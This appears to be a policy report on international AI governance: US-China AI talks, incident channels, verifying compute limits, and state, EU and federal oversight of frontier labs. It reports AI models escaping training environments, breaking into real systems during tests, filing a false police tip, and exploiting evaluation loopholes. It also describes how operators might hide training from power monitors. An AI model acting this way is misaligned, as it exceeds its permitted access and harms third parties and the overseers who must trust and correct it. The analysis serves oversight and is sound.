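In 2026 the two governments tried most of the gentler options. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability" for their relationship and agreed to start new talks on AI safety. In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee attributes part of the momentum to Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had released only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, then began to worry that US companies would have such systems while Chinese telecom and logistics networks were exposed to them. In *Renewed US-China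 AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former US officials say the talks could also benefit Washington by giving it insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

The United States and China discussed AI again at trade talks in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. CNN had published its story about the cargo ship two days earlier, and Huxiu suggests that the story led to the incident channel. Neither government has linked the two, and AI talks had been planned since May, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

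The channel came out of Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announce an AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would happen by November, and China said it would happen in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

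On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability and that Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

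AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent went further the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's account includes Xi's general call for human control but doesn't mention such an agreement. Bessent's wording also doesn't specify which operations count as major.

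It is unclear whether the promised session of the AI dialogue took place. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but Xinhua mentions neither a dialogue session nor the incident channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next session as due in November.

The channel's rules are also unclear. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. In September, Huxiu found that Bessent was leading for the United States, but nobody on the Chinese side had clearly taken charge of the channel. The two sides also disagreed about who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China wanted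 equal terms and did not want Washington to set the threshold alone.

It matters which AI incidents the United States and China agree to report to each other, because there could be many. Huxiu cites a British organization, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI systems acting out of control in July 2026, about ten a day. If governments reported all of them, officials would soon stop reading them. If each government reported only what it considered grave, either could keep quiet about an embarrassing case. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the November talks settle what counts as a major risk, how quickly each side must report it, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't.

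### The case for rivalry

Tension may also have the benefits Clare saw in it, defensive technology and variety in policy. Defences can help against accidents as well as attacks. On policy, he thinks Covid-19 could have been worse if every country had responded as the United States did. The Mythos episode offers some support for the first point, since alarm about American hacking tools gave China a reason to want rules on cyberattacks.

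Countries don't need to be hostile to have different policies. France and Germany regulate nuclear power very differently without preparing to fight each other. Fear also leads governments to spend money on new weapons as well as defences, and I don't know of any good evidence on which effect is larger for AI.

The more serious objection is that détente could let an authoritarian government pull ahead in AI. Carlsmith has this worry about slowing AI development. In the table, this is the worst of the four outcomes, in which you hold back and the rival rushes. If China's leaders gained a decisive advantage in AI, they might use it to entrench their rule at home and extend it abroad, so détente could raise the risk of a power grab while reducing the risk of war.

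The strength of the objection depends on what the United States gives up. It would be strong against an unverified promise to stop training large models, or against selling advanced chips to improve the mood at a summit, but it is much weaker against setting up a phone line between the two governments. So far the two governments have kept talking while competing hard. Huxiu reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The New York talks went ahead anyway, with chip export controls off the agenda. The US Commerce Department tightened those controls again on 16 November, and the leaders still met three days later.

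Stable relations could also make a power grab slightly easier, because leaders who depend on each other's goodwill have less reason to object to each other's domestic use of AI. This drawback seems small compared with a lower risk of war and more time for safety work, but it would grow if the two governments began to run frontier AI jointly.

### Signs that a channel is failing

A crisis channel can fail long before a crisis, and the clearest sign is that test calls go unanswered or are never made. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis requires them to use the channel. If by early 2027 neither government can name an official with the authority to send an alert at any hour, the channel is mostly a formality.

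Silence on a working line is harder to interpret, because it could mean that there were no incidents or that nobody reported them. Officials can check which by comparing the alerts with incidents that became public. EconoTimes describes a case in which an OpenAI model, during internal training and evaluation in June 2026, entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a model did that to a Chinese ministry and Beijing learned of it from a newspaper, the channel would have failed, even if the line itself worked. Another bad sign would be alerts that deny responsibility but contain nothing an engineer can check.

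A government may also use the channel as leverage in other disputes. China suspended or cancelled several military and other talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The present trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If either side postpones the AI talks because of tariffs, chips or Taiwan, the other will learn that it can't count on the channel when relations are at their worst and the need for it is greatest.

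## Preparing states to verify agreements and respond together

Even governments that trust each other completely may be unable to check a promise or handle an emergency together. Suppose Britain and Canada agree to stop their companies training AI models above a certain size. If neither can tell what the other's data centres are being used for, each has only the other's word, and a company in either country could break the limit without its own government finding out. Hostile governments have sometimes had better ways to check an agreement. From 1988, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases under a treaty that neither side would have signed on trust alone.

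Rivals can also develop verification tools together. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, lists verification and risk evaluation among the areas where competitors benefit from cooperating, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety.

### What has to exist before an emergency

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Another swarm might spread to servers in four countries, whose governments would then have only hours to respond.

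The four governments would first need to agree on what counts as an incident. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines one as an event in which an AI system causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A useful definition also has to include near misses, such as a model that copies itself to a foreign server and then sits idle. The 2026 definition might not cover that case, although the governments would most want to hear about it at that stage.

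Each government also needs a named contact who understands the technology and can arrange a response, because a cloud company is unlikely to switch off servers at a foreign diplomat's request. Notification deadlines matter because early information is always incomplete, and officials tend to wait for certainty unless they have a deadline. If they have to report within a day, they will send what they know and correct it later.

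Joint exercises can test whether these preparations work. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational simulation, Polaris II, to test how information and staff would move between countries in a disease outbreak, and the World Internet Conference suggests that organizers of AI exercises could learn from it. Even close allies have only begun to prepare together. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises that the two countries will share more information about frontier AI risks, but they are still "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

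### Three older systems and their limits

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and leave everyone to improvise if prevention fails. A company may have clear triggers for tightening its own safeguards, but other companies and governments don't know what it would do if a trigger were met. This kind of uncertainty discourages preparation. In experiments that Mengesha cites, players had to pay jointly to avert a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger began, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha looks for remedies in three existing systems.

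In the United States, Sector Risk Management Agencies are each responsible for part of the country's critical infrastructure, such as the Department of Energy for energy. Each agency has permanent channels for meeting owners and operators, so a power company in trouble already knows whom to tell. But AI doesn't fit into one sector. If a cyberattack by AI agents disabled the safety systems of a biology laboratory, several agencies might each assume that another was in charge. The relevant agencies also have to be involved. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which coordinates the sector system, was missing from the government's latest AI security project.

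The International Health Regulations oblige countries to notify the World Health Organization of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. Every government then has the same warning and knows that the others have it. But doctors and public laboratories usually detect outbreaks, whereas the company that made an escaped model would probably be the first to notice the escape, and it might prefer not to report it unless domestic law required it to. A model could also spread much further than a virus in 24 hours. Mengesha points out that even for disease, countries' ability to carry out the regulations lags behind their formal commitments.

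The International Atomic Energy Agency's event scale rates nuclear incidents and accidents from 1 to 7, so officials abroad can tell roughly how serious an event is without arguing about wording. The first rating can still be badly wrong. Japan initially rated the Fukushima accident 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. AI has no measure like the amount of radiation released on which to base such a scale. Mengesha gives the example of a model that escapes a laboratory but fails to improve itself further. It may have done no damage so far, but nobody can be sure that it won't.

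All three systems also improved over decades, as officials learned from accidents. Mengesha thinks AI could do too much harm too quickly for governments to learn this way, and proposes a "Scenario Response Registry" to help them start learning earlier. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. Reviewers would then look for gaps, such as two organizations each planning to wait for the other to act. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act.

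The registry could create false confidence, because an organization can describe a response that it has no staff to carry out. Unannounced drills would expose this. If governments collect plans for a year without holding a drill, the registry is probably not improving preparedness.

### Checking a limit on AI training

Suppose several states agree to cap the computation anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking compliance into three tasks: tracking new AI chips, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that declared chips are used only for permitted work.

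New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre. These records would miss chips that were sold before recording began or that disappeared on the way. No worldwide register exists yet. The research group Epoch AI has used mostly public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total.

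Governments can search for undeclared chips by looking for the data centres that house them. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and conspicuous cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer potential whistleblowers. The problem grows as developers learn to train with less computation. In a hypothetical case where a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it would need about 3,700 in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification would fail first in the search for hidden chips.

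At a declared data centre, inspectors can count the chips and compare them with the register. They can also confirm that chips are out of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of chips stacked on a table instead of in server racks, where they can't run. These checks need no new technology, only a government willing to let inspectors in. But inspectors can't tell by watching a working chip whether it is training a new model or running an existing one to answer users' questions (inference).

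Power measurements can help states verify agreements on AI training. During training, thousands of chips calculate, exchange results and start again, so their electricity use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a way to follow that rhythm in the power supply of a whole data centre. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tested eight ways of hiding training, and only varying the amount of work enormously from one round to the next worked. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale tests, hiding training this way also took 93% to 267% more computation to produce an equally good model.

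Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a related idea on real hardware by measuring the electric current drawn by AI chips. A detector learned what permitted work looked like and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, typically within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 separate sensors would send inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need some way to combine the readings.

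A more serious weakness lies in the initial recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the detector learns to treat training as normal and can later miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. To prevent this, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing during the recording, which is what the detector is meant to show. They could avoid this problem by supplying the work themselves.

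Network traffic can also help reveal large-scale training, because chips that train one model together must exchange a lot of data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would limit the connections between chips to allow inference but prevent large-scale training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic as evidence that the operator ran nothing undeclared. Neither measure would work on a cluster that inspectors don't know about.

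Inspectors can also ask for the full record of a declared training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and repeat part of the run to see whether the results match. A log of which models ran and when is much weaker evidence, since an operator could probably fake it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a subtler form of cheating, in which a developer does forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then uses the findings in a large run at a monitored site. To catch this, inspectors would have to read the large run's code and recognise that its methods were new.

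The most ambitious option is a chip that counts its calculations and reports the total, or stops when it reaches a limit. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and put this one among those that still need research. H100 chips already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and they would be easy to tamper with. Leading chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version. It might then take another four years to spread widely enough, and the chips already in data centres would still lack it.

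Ansari rates cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring as usable today. Software that recognises training from power and network data has reached 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but in April Ansari found no systematic tests against operators who cheat and no published false-alarm rates for power monitoring. The two power studies have begun to address this, one with simulated data and the other with less than a day of recordings. So inspectors could already confirm that a declared site had shut down, and governments could probably find a very large hidden one. Neither could yet be confident about a working data centre if a state was helping its operator deceive them.

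### How prepared governments are

The World Internet Conference study assesses 24 countries in six areas of preparation, from laws and institutions to international cooperation. The researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country as of 31 August 2026. They used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S (highest) to D (lowest). The study counts either of the top two grades as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

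| Indicator | Countries with an S or A grade, out of 24 |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared standards | 14 |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | 6 |

Twice as many countries do well at taking part in international bodies as at warning one another and holding joint exercises. The exact counts are less reliable than this pattern. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a confidential arrangement between two intelligence agencies would count as absent. A single European Union law can count once each for France, Germany and Italy. The indicator for joint exercises also covers membership of emergency networks and joint safety notices, so the seven countries may not all have rehearsed an AI emergency.

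The study leaves out military AI, where a misunderstanding between governments could be most dangerous. Its writing group came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the World Internet Conference, which is also based in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was a co-lead, and the contributors included staff of AI developers such as Alibaba and Tencent. Because so much of the team came from one of the countries it graded, the results need outside checking, which the published questions and grading rules make possible.

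The main international group of government AI testers is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its new name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American AI institute, said in February that the institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

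The network met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first guide to good practice. The guide covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, get a model to perform at its best and keep results comparable. The network will turn to AI agents next. That will be harder, because AISI reported on the members' behalf early in the year that they had no settled method for testing whole AI systems as opposed to models. This work should help a Kenyan official understand a Japanese test result, but it doesn't establish whom either official should contact when a model escapes.

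### Where this capacity helps and where it could do harm

Preparing states to verify agreements and respond together helps most against loss of control. Developers can slow down with less fear that a rival is secretly racing ahead, and states that have rehearsed a response could remove copies of an escaped model from several countries at once. War also becomes less likely, because a government that can check a rumour about a secret training run has less reason to bomb the data centre. Sharing reports of near misses could stop a faulty AI agent that failed in one country from blacking out another country's grid.

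A training limit does less to reduce misuse, because attackers can use existing models. A quick warning from abroad might still help. A limit also does little to stop a ruler from seizing power with permitted models, and an international body able to shut down any data centre would itself be worth taking over.

Coordination can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. If three institutes test a model with independent methods that each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. If they all use the same method, that chance could be as high as one in ten, and their agreement would make the wrong answer more convincing. Mengesha recommends compatible procedures over uniform ones. Governments could follow this by sharing a form for reporting incidents while their institutes continue to test models in different ways.

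Verification also creates dangers. A register of every large data centre would give spies and saboteurs a list of targets. False alarms could also lead to accusations. The day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 compliant data centres. A single false alarm could start a crisis between the United States and China. An agreement should therefore require a prompt inspection before either side makes a public accusation. Refusing to admit inspectors would be much stronger evidence of cheating than the alarm.

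## Giving governments sight of frontier AI development

Most knowledge about frontier AI development starts inside a few companies. Without this knowledge, a government can't warn another country about an escaped AI model, prepare hospitals for a new kind of cyberattack, negotiate limits on a capability or stop a dangerous experiment.

The gap is widest for models that companies run internally before release. A developer may spend months testing a new model and using it for research while outsiders don't know it exists. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes incidents at this stage in which Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In a letter to Anthropic published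 by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress wrote that the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Anthropic judged that the models had stayed within the exercises it set them and had never tried to hide their actions. But when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked. During those three months, a law requiring Anthropic to report everything it knew would not have revealed the April break-in to the government.

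When a company does know what its model can do, telling the government early can help on several pathways. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January that can break into hospital networks, and plans to release it on 1 April. Hospitals need ten weeks to repair the weaknesses. They finish in mid-March if the government warns them on 1 January, but if the warning comes 30 days before release, they finish around 11 May, almost six weeks after the model is out.

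Officials could use the same notice to ask whether the model might copy itself to outside servers, or whether grid operators should wait before installing it. Diplomats who know what American companies have built can correct a false rumour in Beijing before it causes a crisis. Officials could also learn from the reports that an executive was secretly using a powerful model to gain political control, but this would not help if the officials receiving them were part of the plot.

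### What a government needs to know

Six kinds of information matter most:

- Training plans and computing power indicate which companies may soon have a much more capable model.
- Capability tests show what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or guiding a novice through making a pathogen.
- Descriptions of safeguards show what blocks those abilities, and for which users the company switches the blocks off.
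- Reports of security breaches tell officials whether somebody else may already have the model.
- Records of internal use show which unreleased models a company runs, and what its AI agents have permission to do.
- Reports of incidents and near misses show where the tests or safeguards were wrong.

A company can omit something important from a risk report by mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". Officials who relied on the original report would have been misinformed even if nobody had meant to mislead them.

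### Five ways of finding out

In voluntary testing, a company gives a government institute access to a model before release. Government testers may know things the company doesn't, such as classified details of nuclear weapons, so they can catch abilities that the company's own tests would miss. But they see only what the company offers, and the company can end the arrangement. Bengio and colleagues also found that models were exploiting loopholes in such tests more often.

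Mandatory reporting covers companies that would rather not cooperate, and it makes some lies punishable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. But reports can't include what a company hasn't discovered, and companies have little reason to volunteer anything outside the legal definitions.

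An audit can show whether a company does what it promises. If a company says it monitors all its AI agents, an auditor can compare the list of agents with the monitoring logs. But the same auditor might approve a company that follows a bad procedure perfectly. Auditors with the right skills are also scarce. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed annual audits until 2030 so that an auditing industry could grow. The final law doesn't require annual audits.

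Resident evaluators are government staff who work inside an AI company. They could learn about an internal model in the week researchers start using it, without waiting for a report. The US nuclear regulator already stations inspectors at power plants. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed the damage as acid ate almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, and plant workers found the hole in 2002. Evaluators at an AI company could also miss a serious problem, especially if they came to trust the colleagues they saw every day.

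Whistleblowers can reveal what a company is deliberately hiding, provided that someone inside knows about it and is willing to report it. In a 2024 open letter quoted in a California State Assembly analysis, current and former OpenAI employees complained that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. SB 53 now forbids retaliation against employees who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

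These protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, although other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to a later California Legislature analysis. This could be a serious omission. The Next Web reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. A contractor who reported such an incident to the state would not have SB 53's protection.

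### State and European rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the later two in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union regulates general-purpose models through its AI Act (2024) and a voluntary code of practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show they comply with the Act.

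| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation that triggers the rules | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | More than 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Revenue that triggers extra duties | Over $500 million a year | Same | Same | None |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
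| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Every 3 months | Every 3 months, or another agreed schedule | No separate duty |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Through general EU law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
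| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; published safety frameworks from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

All three states also set a 24-hour deadline when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay the deadline by waiting for certainty.

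The state threshold is 10^26 calculations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A company can estimate how many calculations training will use before it begins, but more efficient methods could produce an equally capable model that stays below the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

The European rules give earlier notice than California's. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends. A Californian developer can wait until the day of release to publish its main safety report, and it doesn't have to publish one if it never offers the model to anyone outside the company.

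The quarterly summaries are meant to cover internal use, but a company could finish a model, use it for ten weeks and release it between two summaries. The states also define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Lawful activity by the federal government is excluded, which leaves part of the power-grab pathway outside the reports.

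The state fines may be too small to matter. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. California cut its top fine from $10 million during debate on the bill, and New York's amendment reduced its fines by 90%. The final New York law also dropped audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Bad publicity and lawsuits may influence a large developer more than the fines do.

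### The dispute over federal licensing

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for companies to give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

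The order does not require companies to get a licence before they act, and one forced withdrawal and one request are weak evidence of a pattern. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* says that, days before the Illinois bill moved forward, Trump cancelled a plan to give the government power to vet frontier models.

But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best models for 19 days will probably wait until officials are satisfied, even if the law doesn't require it to. If so, Lawfare's description fits. The arrangement also lacks the protections companies usually get under a licensing law, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release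 Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The dispute would be easier to settle if a company released a leading model without first offering it to the government. If officials did nothing, the arrangement could fairly be called voluntary.

Congress is considering a more formal system. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

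- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is plainly licensing.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

Approval before release comes late if a company has already used the model internally for months. Resident evaluators could learn about the model sooner if the law gave them access to unreleased models. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, they would not start until around September 2028.

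### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, and indicated it might have information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model filled in the form, and published its own report two days later.

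Anthropic learned of the tip more than two months after it was sent, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The exact day it found out matters because the deadlines run from when the company learns of an event, not from the event itself. The table uses an assumed discovery date of 1 October and treats the New York and Illinois laws as if they were already in force.

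| Rule | Did the tip require a report? | Deadline if it had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | No | 16 October, day 90 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | 4 October, day 78 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | 4 October, day 78 |
| EU AI Act and code | No | 3 to 16 October, depending on the harm |
| June executive order | No known duty | None |

The state laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The tip hurt nobody and misled the police, not Anthropic. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so this one may also fall below the computation threshold. The European rules would not apply to a harmless form in Pennsylvania, and the executive order deals with access to models before release.

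New York's original definition was broader. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a duty to report events that increased the risk of critical harm, including autonomous behaviour by a model. Even under that definition, Anthropic could have argued that a single spam tip did not increase that risk. Among the congressional proposals, the SAFE AI Act's liability rule fits this case best, but the police would have had little damage to claim for.

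In the table, Anthropic takes 75 days to discover the tip, while the state deadlines differ by only 12 days. Shortening California's deadline to 72 hours would therefore help much less than making companies check what their agents do on other people's computers. The definitions in the state laws matter even more. The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests were far more serious than the tip, but they probably didn't qualify either, since no one has reported a death or injury.

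Fortune reports that Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved in the incidents it had found. The authorities learned about the tip anyway, but they depended on a company choosing to tell them. A better rule would cover any unauthorized action by an AI agent on an outside system. Companies could list harmless cases monthly and report serious ones immediately.

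### Overload, secrecy, leaks and control

Officials can receive good information and still not know what to do with it. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. If a company reports that its model tried to disable a monitor, someone there has to judge whether the company's explanation makes sense. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. That money can pay for specialists, though AI companies will compete to hire the same people. It would be a bad sign if an office received reports for a year and never asked a company about them.

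Secrecy can keep dangerous details from attackers, but it can also protect officials and companies from criticism. All three states exempt incident reports from public disclosure. The public will get yearly summaries without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Even officials may see only part of the evidence. An earlier text of the Illinois law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets companies redact audit reports before giving them to the state. Members of Congress also complained in their letter that Anthropic had refused to give them information they had requested about its security incidents.

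Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a full account of how a model broke into a network could help someone repeat the attack. But a legislature can question the agency that received a report without publishing it. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to legislators and the federal government. Requiring them to show reports of serious incidents to a small legislative committee would make it harder for one office to suppress a warning.

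Thieves and spies could also use a leaked report to find weak safeguards. SB 53 limits access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. Governments can reduce the danger further by asking companies for less. For example, they rarely need a copy of the model weights when an evaluator can test the model on the company's own computers.

The hardest problem is that governments could use this visibility to control AI companies. Officials who know which unreleased model is best at hacking could demand it for their own use and threaten to block the company's next release if the company refuses. Governments do need some control, because a warning helps only if somebody can act on it. A law can require a written reason and prompt court review whenever the government blocks a model. It can also keep the office that receives safety reports separate from the agencies that buy AI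 for the military and the police. These limits would not restrain a government willing to ignore its courts, and that government could use the reports to find the most capable unreleased models.

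## Protecting model weights and AI research from theft and sabotage

Laws on frontier AI bind the company that built a model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and never report an incident. A saboteur can do harm without stealing anything, by changing how a model behaves before the company deploys it.

### What attackers could take or change

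The weights of a leading model are the most concentrated target. They hold the result of months of computation in files that a company can, at least in principle, keep in a few places. Training methods are harder to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that these ideas are found in code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. It identifies 44 ways an attacker could get them.

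Training data and code also need protection from tampering, because someone can alter a company's files without stealing them, and the company may not know what was changed. In a June 2026 regulatory proposal, Anthropic counted both unauthorized copying and malicious modification of model weights as critical safety incidents.

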